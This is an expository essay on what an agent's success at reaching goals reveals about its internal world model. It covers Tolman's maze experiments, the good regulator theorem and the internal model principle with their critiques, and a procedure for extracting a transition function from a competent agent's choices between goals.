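# What an agent's success at reaching goals reveals about its internal model of the world

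## What does it mean to say an agent has a model of its world?

In artificial intelligence and psychology, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a person, a chess program or a delivery robot. A world model is something inside the agent that matches how those surroundings work well enough for the agent to predict the results of an action before taking it. Sometimes the builders of a machine put the model there and know where it is. More often, an observer can see only the agent's behaviour and must infer from its successes whether it has a model and what the model represents. Psychologists argued over that inference in the 1940s. Theorists have tried to formalize it as theorems since 1970, with renewed effort since 2025.

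Writers on internal models still return to Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which describes reasoning in three steps. A thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction. In this way, an engineer can learn that a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the water level at a given place. Craik counted it as a model because it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and prepare for situations before they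 arose. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

### A robot on three tiles

A simple example helps define the terms. A robot stands on one of three tiles, A, B or C, and has two actions, "forward" and "back". From A, "forward" moves the robot to B with probability 0.7; otherwise, its wheels slip and it stays on A. From B, "forward" always moves it to C, and on C, "forward" has no effect. "Back" takes the robot to A from any tile.

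| Tile and action | Chance of A next | Chance of B next | Chance of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forward | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, forward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, forward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any tile, back | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tile the robot stands on is the state of this world. The table is its transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current tile and the action, and they never change, so the world is a controlled Markov process. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves its results for worlds of this type that have finitely many states, at least two actions and some way of getting from any state to any other. The three-tile world meets these conditions. The robot also sees which tile it is on; when an agent's observations don't determine the state, the world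 is called partially observable.

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does, given what it has seen so far. "Always go forward" is a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard definition, which lets a policy assign probabilities to actions, so "go forward nine times in ten and back otherwise" is also a policy. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so an owner can ask the same robot to reach B today and C tomorrow. Richens and colleagues build their goals as sequences of simple conditions, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. "Reach C, then A, then B" has three sub-goals, so its goal depth is three.

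How good is such an agent? The failure rate, written δ, measures its shortfall against the best that any policy could do:

chance that the agent reaches the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

Suppose the robot is on A and the goal is to be on B at the next step. No policy can succeed with probability greater than 0.7. A robot that goes forward nine times in ten succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is nine tenths of the best possible, so its failure rate is 0.1. A robot that always goes forward has a failure rate of zero, even though it misses the goal three times in ten. Richens and colleagues say an agent has failure rate δ if the inequality holds for every goal up to some depth n. For simplicity, they also assume that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. This excludes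 the robot that goes forward only nine times in ten. They do not require the agent to satisfy any axioms of rationality or to have any particular design.

### Three things that people call a world model

Zhu finds the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since it now covers several things, including predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. The most useful distinction for judging what an agent's success reveals is between state representations, predictive world models and causal models.

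A state representation is an internal encoding of how the world is now. In the three-tile robot, it could be a memory cell that holds 0 on A, 1 on B and 2 on C. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use "world model" in this sense. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network converts camera images of a living room into a position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave aside whether the network can predict where the next movement will lead.

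A predictive world model does include that. Richens and colleagues define it as any approximation of the transition function whose errors stay within a known bound. If the robot has stored 0.68 where the true figure is 0.7, its error is 0.02, and its predictions will be only slightly off. It will estimate its chance of getting off A within two tries at 0.90, when the true chance is 0.91. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such a model has to capture only what useful prediction and control require, which is close to what Craik thought about the tide predictor.

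A causal model also records which variables affect which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes one from outside. For example, the robot's wheels might slip because the floor at A is damp, and the damp might also turn on a warning lamp. The transition function contains the number 0.7 but not the reason for it. With a causal model, the robot could work out that drying the floor would improve its chances and that unscrewing the lamp would not. It could not work this out from the transition function, however accurate, because that function covers only the robot's own two actions, "forward" and "back".

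Even a predictive model may cover only part of the world. If the robot moves between A and B forever, always going forward on A and back on B, a model could predict everything that happens perfectly without including what forward does on B. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the environment contains a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, the other leaves it as it is, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. An agent that can hold the coin still for any number of steps can reach infinitely many degrees of confidence about it, so a model of the environment under every course of action needs infinitely many states. A controller that never holds the coin for more than two steps in a row reaches only finitely many degrees of confidence, and a finite model can predict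 everything it will ever do and see. That controller's good performance could therefore hardly be evidence that it has the infinite model.

### Encoded, represented, used

Claims that an agent has a model also differ in strength. The weakest is that the agent encodes some information, meaning that somebody could recover the information from it. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a long table. A patient analyst could reconstruct the rules from that table, so the program encodes them. Li and colleagues still think it unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game, and most people would probably agree. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a claim about encoding, because it shows that an observer can compute the transition function from a competent agent's choices among goals.

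An agent represents the information if some part inside it stands for that information, as the memory cell stands for the robot's tile. In neural networks, researchers usually look for such a part with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen feature of the world from the network's activations. Li and colleagues insist that the probe be simple, typically linear. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the network's solution. Li and colleagues add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the feature from the raw input. If the vacuum cleaner's position were already easy to read from the camera picture, finding it in the activations would reflect what the camera supplied rather than what the network had worked out.

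Use is a stronger matter: the agent acts by way of the part in question. The natural test is an activation intervention, in which an experimenter changes the inner activity and watches whether behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text; when they held it at one, positive text. (Li and colleagues call a world model of this sort "causal", which is a claim about its effect on the network and has nothing to do with whether it contains causes.)

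A system can represent information without using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the final layer of vision networks that count objects, probes read the count accurately from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity no longer changed the network's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which the category of a seen object could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people sorted the objects.

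However, experimenters can show that a system uses some internal activity before they know what that activity represents. In the middle layers of the counting networks, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. *Use and usability* (2026) describes an older case, in which research on how frogs detect prey identified neural activity that supports the detection. People still dispute exactly what that activity represents.

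### Agents built with and without a model

Engineers also distinguish between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent has a component built to predict the environment, and uses it to choose what to do. Given a new goal, a model-based version of the three-tile robot would use its stored table to compute each course of action's chance of success, then take the best one. Li and colleagues remark that the model is no mystery in this case, because the designers decided where to put it.

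A model-free agent has no such component. A model-free robot might learn by trial and error a score for each action on each tile under each goal, and then always take the action with the highest score. An observer could be unable to tell the two robots apart. The label "model-free" describes how an agent was built, but the agent may still learn a model during training. Li and colleagues point to model-free navigation agents in which Wijmans and colleagues found evidence of inner maps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can do without models altogether because the world is its own best model. If model-free agents can learn models without being designed to, and some agents may need none, then we can't tell whether an agent has a model from its label or from a good record on one task.

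### Rats in a changed maze

If the three-tile robot's only goal is to reach C eventually, always going forward is certain to succeed. That would still be true if forward worked from A one time in ten, or nine times in ten, so an observer learns nothing about the 0.7 from this success. To learn whether the robot has the right number, the observer has to set a task on which a robot that has it would behave differently from one that doesn't.

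The psychologist Edward Tolman faced this difficulty with rats. The prevailing behaviourist view was that an animal in a maze learns associations between stimuli and responses, such as turning left at a particular corner. Tolman believed that it learns where things are, and later called this knowledge a "cognitive map". Both accounts predict that the rat will find the food on a route it has practised. Their predictions differ once the experimenter blocks that route and offers others, because a rat that has only learned to turn left has no basis for choosing among paths it has never seen.

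*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) re-examines the best-known of these experiments, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published in 1946. Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to reach food. After each rat had made the full trip five times, the experimenters blocked the runway, removed the food box and fitted 18 straight paths around the platform like the rays of a sun. Path 6 led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, and nine took path 1, at the edge of the array. The experimenters left six paths out of the count, so if the rats had chosen at random, between four and five would be expected on each of the other twelve.

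By itself, this result is good evidence against a pure habit of turning but weaker evidence for a map, because a rat could take path 6 for other reasons. The only lamp in the room stood behind the food, so a rat might have headed for the light. Or it might have tracked the direction of the food by keeping a running sum of its own movements. That would be a modest state representation, with no knowledge of how places connect. This second explanation fits badly with the rats' avoidance of the paths on either side of path 6, since such sums are imprecise. The scoring was also generous. A rat that ran down one of the six uncounted paths got a second choice, and the average rat explored for about three and a half minutes before committing to a path.

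The larger problem is that the result has not replicated reliably. Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments in all. Subjects preferred the shortcut more than chance in 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured a path next to the blocked one, which looks much more like habit, and in 26% they had no preference. None of the six studies from the twenty years after the original reproduced the effect. The lamp does not explain the discrepancy, since rats in later versions almost never headed for the light, and neither does the breed, sex or training of the animals. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze on its own is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation. Textbooks have been slow to change, and van Duijn and colleagues still present the shortcuts as something Tolman showed. What Tolman meant by a map is also disputed. Delmore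 (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's 1948 article on the subject in the light of later psychology badly distorts it.

An observer can still learn more from an agent's success after a change than from its success on the practised route, but only to the extent that the change rules out other explanations, and one change rules out few of them. Failure is even harder to interpret. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for human participants and moved the light for some of them. Many of these participants followed the light away from the goal. But when participants were put back at the centre and asked to point to where the goal had been, the group that had taken the shortcut most often did no better than the others. People who had not taken the shortcut evidently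 knew, at least roughly, where it led, and had chosen their path for other reasons.

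## Must a good controller be a model of what it controls?

The first theorem to infer a model from success came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator is anything that holds some outcome steady against disturbances, such as a thermostat, an airport control tower or the part of the brain that controls body temperature. Engineers had treated building a model as one way among several to regulate a system. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that it was necessary. They concluded that a brain that regulates well and efficiently enough to keep an organism alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

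Many readers believed them and concluded much more than the proof supports. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) cites psychologists who treat the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models of the kind that could simulate possible futures. It also cites a guide for new robotics students that presents the theorem as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model.

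### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem involves three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In a heated room, for example, S could be the weather, which is cold on half of days and mild on the rest. R is whether the heater is on or off. Z is how the room feels, which is comfortable if the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather, chilly if it is off in cold weather, and stuffy if it is on in mild weather.

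What makes a regulator good? One could list the acceptable outcomes and ask whether Z always falls among them. Conant and Ashby discuss this definition (their example is a hunter who shoots at a pheasant, where the acceptable outcomes are hits), but for the proof they choose another. They call regulation successful if the entropy of Z is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes z, and p(z) is the probability of each. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Conant and Ashby like it because it also works for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Suppose the heater is off on every mild day but comes on for only half of the cold ones. The room is then comfortable with probability 0.75 and chilly with probability 0.25,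 which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the heater comes on every cold day, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. Entropy does not depend on whether anybody wants the outcome. As Thobani points out, a regulator that forced Z to the same bad value every time would also minimize it.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of S, so that it takes exactly one action in each state of the system. The proof has two steps. First, if an optimal regulator sometimes took different actions in the same state, and those actions led to different outcomes, it could take the action with the more likely outcome a little more often. This would make the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. But an optimal regulator's entropy is already as low as it can be, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.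 The half-hearted heater is not optimal because its actions in the same state lead to different outcomes, and repairing it raises the probability of comfort from 0.75 to 1.

This still allows randomness that has no effect on Z. If the room had two equally good heaters, the regulator could choose between them at random every cold morning. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by always using the same heater. Doing the same for every state of the system leaves a rule, h: S → R, with one action per state. They call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system, because h maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions.

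The proof allows h to send every state to the same action. Thobani gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. The simplest optimal regulator always uses the same angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. Its action is a constant function of S, so it counts as a model of the hole's position, even though the angle gives no information about where the hole is.

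The word "every" in the title is also wrong. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and say only that these are needlessly complex. The mathematician John Baez pointed out the gap between the title and the theorem in a 2016 blog post. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues credit him with the point in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), and agree that the theorem covers only some good regulators. Even the appeal to simplicity is doubtful, since a regulator without noise may be harder to build than a noisy one.

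Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, finds another fault. Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that receives information about disturbances and has to interpret it, but their proof lets the regulator respond to S directly. A regulator that only passed on its input would then count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. An observer who knows that a regulator is optimal can conclude from the theorem only that its actions line up with the states of the system, which comes close to restating what good regulation is.

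### A memory that has to serve many goals

Wentworth's repair first gives the regulator evidence X, such as a reading from an outdoor thermometer, instead of S itself. If X determines S, the old proof still works, and the simplest optimal regulator still acts as a function of S. It therefore behaves as though it had worked out the weather and then chosen an action, but a table that pairs thermometer readings with heater settings would produce the same behaviour.

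Usually the evidence X leaves some doubt about the state S. Wentworth handles this by replacing low entropy with high expected utility, the average payoff weighted by the probability of each state. The expected utility of each action depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence. A regulator without pointless variation therefore responds in the same way to any two pieces of evidence with the same posterior, so its action is a function of the posterior. (Wentworth is not sure whether this also holds for the entropy measure.) But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it used the posterior, and a lookup table could again produce the same behaviour.

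The key change is a delay between when the regulator observes X and when it acts. The regulator stores a summary of X, called M, and later receives a second input, Y, which determines the payoffs. It must then choose its action using only M and Y, because X is no longer available. M must hold as little information as possible while still letting the regulator act optimally.

Suppose someone looks at the morning sky, writes a short note and then forgets the sky. At noon they learn the fee for hiring an umbrella and must use the note to decide whether to hire one. They should do so whenever the probability of rain is greater than the ratio of the fee to the cost of getting wet. Suppose a grey sky means rain with probability 0.6 and a black sky means rain with probability 0.8. If the ratio is always 0.5, hiring is right under either sky, so the note doesn't need to distinguish them. If the ratio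 is sometimes 0.7, hiring is right under a black sky and wrong under a grey one, so the note has to record which it was. If the ratio can be anything between 0 and 1, then for any two skies with different probabilities of rain, there is some fee at which the right decisions differ. The shortest adequate note must therefore distinguish all such skies and ignore every other difference, since two skies with the same probability of rain never call for different decisions.

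This is Wentworth's theorem in miniature. Provided that the possible games are rich enough to separate any two posteriors in this way, the minimal summary takes the same value for two pieces of evidence x and x′ exactly when their posteriors agree:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The note may use any code, such as a coloured dot for each probability, but it has exactly one symbol for each posterior.

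This result improves on the 1970 theorem. The summary is a part of the regulator, and all the information from X that affects the regulator's action passes through it, so the information is represented and used as well as encoded. The result also connects the content of the memory to the variety of goals, since with one fixed fee the note would hold almost nothing. But much of the conclusion comes from Wentworth's assumptions that memory is a separate stage, play is perfect and storage is minimal. If storage didn't have to be minimal, the regulator could keep a photograph of the sky instead, which would contain the probability of rain only in the sense that an expert could work it out from the picture. And if S is just today's weather, the summary represents a state and contains nothing about how weather changes. The knowledge that black skies mean rain four times in five is in the rule that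 turns skies into notes, and the theorem doesn't specify the internal structure of that rule, which could be a lookup table.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby were thinking mainly of regulators that sense a disturbance before it does any harm. A cow in a cold wind feels the air on its skin and generates heat before its blood cools. It also has a reflex that responds to a fall in blood temperature, but they consider this only a reserve, because a regulator that waits for errors can never eliminate them. That is true if the disturbances are unpredictable, but control engineers have shown that such a regulator can do better when the disturbance follows a rule.

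On a long, even hill, a car's cruise control has to supply 10 extra units of push to hold the set speed. A controller that supplies 5 units for each kilometre per hour of shortfall will settle at 2 kilometres per hour too slow, because it supplies the 10 units only while that shortfall lasts. A stronger response shrinks the error but never removes it. The usual remedy is an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the shortfall and pushes in proportion to the total. While the car is slow, the total grows. When the speed is right, the total stops changing and the push stays at 10 without any remaining error. The total is then constant, like the slope, and in that limited but exact sense the integrator copies the hill. If the road rose and fell in a regular rhythm, the controller would need a component that varied in the same rhythm.

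The internal model principle generalizes this. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proves a version for linear systems. A regulator that keeps working when the system's properties shift slightly must have feedback from the regulated variable and must also contain a model of the dynamics behind the outside signals. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates the idea using only sets and functions. It divides the world into the exosystem, which generates the outside signals, the plant, which is controlled, and the controller. In the example, these are the road, the car and the cruise control. Suppose the road now repeats a cycle of four equal stretches: a climb, a level stretch, a descent and another level stretch.

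Wonham makes four assumptions. Internal stability means that, from any starting state, the whole system ends up in a pattern where the state of the road determines the states of the car and the controller. Perfect regulation means that the speed eventually becomes exactly right and stays right. Error feedback means that the outside world can influence the controller only through an error, so while the speed is right, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Exosystem detectability means that, while regulation is perfect, someone watching only the controller could work out where the car is on the road from the controller's successive states.

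From these assumptions it follows that the controller has its own rule for getting from one state to the next, that this rule runs in step with the road, and that no two states of the road share a controller state. If γ(e) is the controller state that goes with road state e, α_E moves the road forward one step and α_C does the same for the controller, then running in step means

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e))

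Moving the road forward and then looking up the controller's state gives the same result as looking up the controller's state and then moving that state forward.

The two level stretches show why the last part of the conclusion holds. Both need the same push, and the controller receives no outside input while the speed is right. If it were in the same state on both stretches, it would act identically after each, although a descent follows one and a climb follows the other. The controller must therefore keep track of its place in the cycle as well as the push it needs now. This looks much more like a predictive model than anything in the 1970 theorem.

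A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an introduction for non-specialists, objected that the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion. Detectability already guarantees that different road states lead to different sequences of controller states, and error feedback guarantees that a controller's present state determines the rest of its sequence, so different road states need different controller states. The introduction's writer accepted this description. On that reading, the principle is interesting because it claims that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they do their job.

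Many control systems don't meet the assumptions of the internal model principle. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that if there is noise, and the aim is only to stay within some margin of the target, the controller has to keep reacting even when the system is within that margin. Error feedback requires the controller to run by itself at such times, and it never does. Ordinary thermostats work like this. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to motivate the requirement that each state of the environment go with exactly one state of the whole system, their version of what Wonham calls internal stability. Without this requirement, they can still show that the controller is a simplified image of the full system, including the controller itself. But they count an image as a model even when the controller's part of the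 system and the rest don't influence each other, and they call such models trivial.

### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani's objection applies even where all four assumptions hold. The counterexample is a passive device, the suspension spring of a bicycle.

The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. The ground's state is its current height and the change in height at the next step. Thobani stipulates that this change halves at every step until it has fallen below 0.1, and then becomes zero. If the ground starts at height 0 and is about to rise by 0.8, its heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and it stays at 1.55. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level, which happens once the ground has stopped changing. Each height presses on the spring with a different force and gives it a different length, so the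 spring's length and its change at each step mirror the ground's state perfectly.

All four assumptions hold. The ground fixes the states of the spring and the frame, the bicycle ends up level, one can recover the ground's starting state from the successive lengths of the spring, and no change of force reaches the spring once the ground is flat. The spring therefore contains a model of the terrain by the criteria of the internal model principle. Thobani thinks it plainly does not, for two reasons. The spring does not use its match with the ground to predict the terrain or to work out what state to be in. It also carries information about the ground only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment, so nobody could detach it and run it forward to predict what comes next.

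The ground in this example flattens by itself, so the only rule left to copy is "stay the same". That doesn't make the example unfair, because an integrator on an even hill copies only that rule too. But an integrator keeps its total when cut off from the car, whereas a spring extends as soon as someone lifts the bicycle. Both devices satisfy the four assumptions, so those assumptions cannot establish that a controller keeps its state when disconnected, as only the integrator does.

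Wonham could exclude the spring by adding that the outside world must not affect the controller at all while regulation is perfect. But Thobani gives another example, adapted from an argument about computation by the philosopher David Chalmers. Waves hit a beach at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. At time 0 a wave strikes a rock. If the wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the sea; if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is. It also contains a clock of sorts, because it gives off radiation in a pattern that never repeats.

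The rock's position and its clock together determine the height of every later wave. A rock on the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time, goes with a high wave, and the other combinations go with a low one. If we sort the rock's states into these two groups, the rock changes groups exactly when the waves change height, although the sea no longer touches it. It therefore meets the criteria for an internal model, including the added requirement. The problem is that we chose the groups by looking at the waves, and nothing in the rock makes the members of a group alike. Thobani adds that a person could not use the rock to predict the waves without an endless list of its states. That seems too strong for waves that simply alternate, because anyone who could read the time from the radiation would only need to check whether it was odd or even. In this case, however, the prediction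 would depend mostly on the person's rule.

Thobani concludes that matching is too easy to achieve to make something a model, and sets further conditions. Some variables in the model must serve as predictions about variables in the target system, and the controller, or whoever else is using the model, must be able to use the match to guide its success at a task. The model may also need to be able to run without constant outside input, though Thobani considers complete independence too strict a requirement and suggests that some degree of it could be enough. These conditions require representation and use, whereas the internal model principle provides only encoding. Some enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its environment, will reject them, because they hold that the model lies in the controller's whole dynamics, including its actions, and needs no representation.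 Thobani replies that they then need some other explanation of why the rock doesn't have a model.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Baltieri's, accept that matches are easy to find and build a theorem on that basis. They conclude that an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs about its environment whenever the regulator succeeds.

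In Virgo and colleagues' setup, the agent's internal state determines its action, and a sensor reading then determines its next state. The environment is deterministic, though the sensors may reveal only part of it. An observer specifies which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is what they call a regulating set, a collection of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

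A crude thermostat with two states, on and off, shows how the construction works. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then reports whether the room is at 20 degrees or above. If it is, the thermostat's next state is off; otherwise, its next state is on. The good temperatures are 18 to 21 degrees. If the thermostat is on at 19, the room warms to 20 and the thermostat switches off; the room then cools to 19 and the thermostat switches on again. These two combinations, on at 19 and off at 20, form a regulating set. A larger regulating set contains every starting point from which the room stays within the good range: on at 18, 19 or 20, and off at 19, 20 or 21.

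The observer now interprets each state of the thermostat as a belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set.

| Regulating set the observer chooses | "Belief" while on | "Belief" while off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19 | 20 |
| Largest | 18, 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |

These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees and that the heater is on will expect 19, 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reports less than 20, only 19 is left. The thermostat stays on, and its attributed belief is again "18, 19 or 20", which is vaguer than it could be but includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting, but they forbid a belief that rules out a temperature the evidence has left open.

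They prove that an agent is a good regulator, for a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs that the observer attributes to it in this way update consistently, are free of contradiction in at least one state, and imply in every state that the goal is being met. Beyond the definition of regulation, the theorem assumes only that the setting is deterministic and that time is divided into steps. It does not require error feedback, detectability, minimal memory or a simple agent. It covers agents that regulate their own bodies as well as those that regulate their surroundings, and in both cases the beliefs are about the environment.

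The equivalence also covers a doorstop, which has one state, takes no readings and holds the door open by being there. The observer can credit it with the unchanging belief that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief is consistent because the world never leaves that set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. At the other extreme they put a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs attributed to the detective would change with every clue and reflect what the detective really knows. Artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seem to contradict Conant and Ashby, fall somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues leave measuring how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment for later work.

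The theorem answers the charge of triviality in one respect. The dynamics constrain which beliefs an observer can attribute to a successful agent, so Virgo and colleagues are right to say that the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary. Suppose an observer claimed that when the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 21 degrees. The thermostat would then have to believe that the room will be at 22 degrees a moment later, which is outside the range it is supposed to maintain. Judged by its own beliefs, it would not be a good regulator, so the observer could not describe it as one.

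Thobani's main objection still holds for this theorem, though. The thermostat switches on because of a sensor reading, and the belief "18, 19 or 20" is only the observer's label for the state it is in. Another observer, who picked the smaller regulating set, would say that the same thermostat in the same state was certain the room was at 19. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers must begin building a regulator by building a model. Baltieri and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, that every model in the sense of the internal model principle also gives rise to an interpretation in terms of beliefs, but these beliefs take no account of what the controller observes.

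The equivalence also limits what we can learn from success. The thermostat's beliefs are just the regulating set in another notation, so an observer must already know how the room warms and cools to write them down, and cannot learn it from them. The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues uses a different notion of a model, and its observer does not need to know the transition probabilities in advance.

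## How can an agent's choices between goals reveal how its world works?

In the umbrella example, we can also work out the probability of rain from someone's correct choices. If they are right to hire an umbrella at a fee of 70% of the cost of getting wet, and right to refuse at 80%, the probability of rain is between 0.7 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues extract a world model from an agent in a similar way. They offer the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways, change the terms a little at a time, and note where its choice switches.

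The observer has to know which states and actions exist and that the agent is competent. They don't need to look inside the agent or watch it finish a task, because the procedure uses only the first action the agent takes under each goal. Extraction is the reverse of planning, since it derives the model from the policy and the goals.

### A choice about ten tries

Imagine that the observer wants to find out how often "forward" takes the three-tile robot from A to B. The answer is 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. They settle on ten tries and a threshold k, and give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

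- Go forward now, and then land on B in at most k of the next ten tries.
- Go back now, and then land on B in more than k of the next ten tries.

A try means going forward from A. The opening action doesn't count as a try and only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing. The robot then makes ten tries with no time limit, returning to A between tries if it has left. Since the alternatives begin with different actions, the robot must decide before it sees how the tries turn out.

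If k is 0, the first alternative requires ten slips in a row, which has about a six-in-a-million chance, so a sensible robot goes back and tries for more than zero successes. If k is 10, "at most ten" is certain and "more than ten" is impossible, so the robot goes forward. Its first action must therefore switch from back to forward at some point as k rises from 0 to 10.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Perfect robot chooses | Robot with δ = 0.5 may choose |
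|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 | either |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 | either |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 | at most 8 |

A perfect robot switches at k = 7, the lowest threshold at which "at most k" is the better bet. The observer estimates the probability by subtracting a half and dividing by the number of tries, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. The estimate can't be much more precise with ten tries, because a perfect robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the robot would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

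A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has more freedom, because it may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative's chance is at least half of the better one's. At k = 6, "at most 6" has a chance of 0.350, which is just over half of the 0.650 chance of "more than 6", so the robot may already switch. At k = 7 it may still choose "more than 7", but at k = 8 it must choose "at most 8". The switch can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

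More tries make up for this unreliability. With 100 tries, the same robot has to switch somewhere from 68 to 72, so the estimate lies between 0.675 and 0.715. As the tries increase, the share of successes clusters more tightly around 0.7, so a wrong choice at any given distance from 0.7 soon becomes almost certain to fail.

The observer repeats this for every other combination of tile, action and next tile to fill in the rest of the transition function. They can find each switch without testing every value of k by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, which takes four questions for ten tries.

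### Why the choice depends on only one probability

The chances in the table don't depend on the rest of the robot's world, such as what "forward" does on B. The proof mainly has to show this, because in a larger world the agent might have to take a long and risky route back to the starting state after each try.

Richens and colleagues first imagine that the agent has an extra action that returns it to the starting state immediately from anywhere. An extra action can't lower the best possible chance of reaching a goal, because the agent can always ignore it. With it, the tries simply follow one after another. If p is the probability of success in one try, the number of successes X in N tries follows the binomial distribution:

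P(X = r) = [N! / (r! (N − r)!)] × p^r × (1 − p)^(N − r)

They then show that an agent without the extra action can do equally well. It can get from any state to any other, so it always has a route back with a nonzero chance of working. If that route fails, it can try again from wherever it ended up, so with no deadline it will eventually return with probability 1. The best possible chance of success is therefore P(X ≤ k) for "at most k" and P(X > k) for "more than k", whatever the rest of the world is like.

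This argument uses nearly all of the theorem's assumptions. The agent can always return because the world has finitely many states and each is reachable from every other. The tries are independent and share the same p because the transition probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action. Full observation lets the agent see when it has returned, and a deterministic policy makes its first action a clear choice between alternatives. The world must also have at least two actions, so that the agent has two ways to begin. Later work relaxes the assumptions of full observation and a deterministic policy.

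The competence condition then turns each choice into an inequality:

if the agent chooses "at most k": P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k)

if the agent chooses "more than k": P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X ≤ k)

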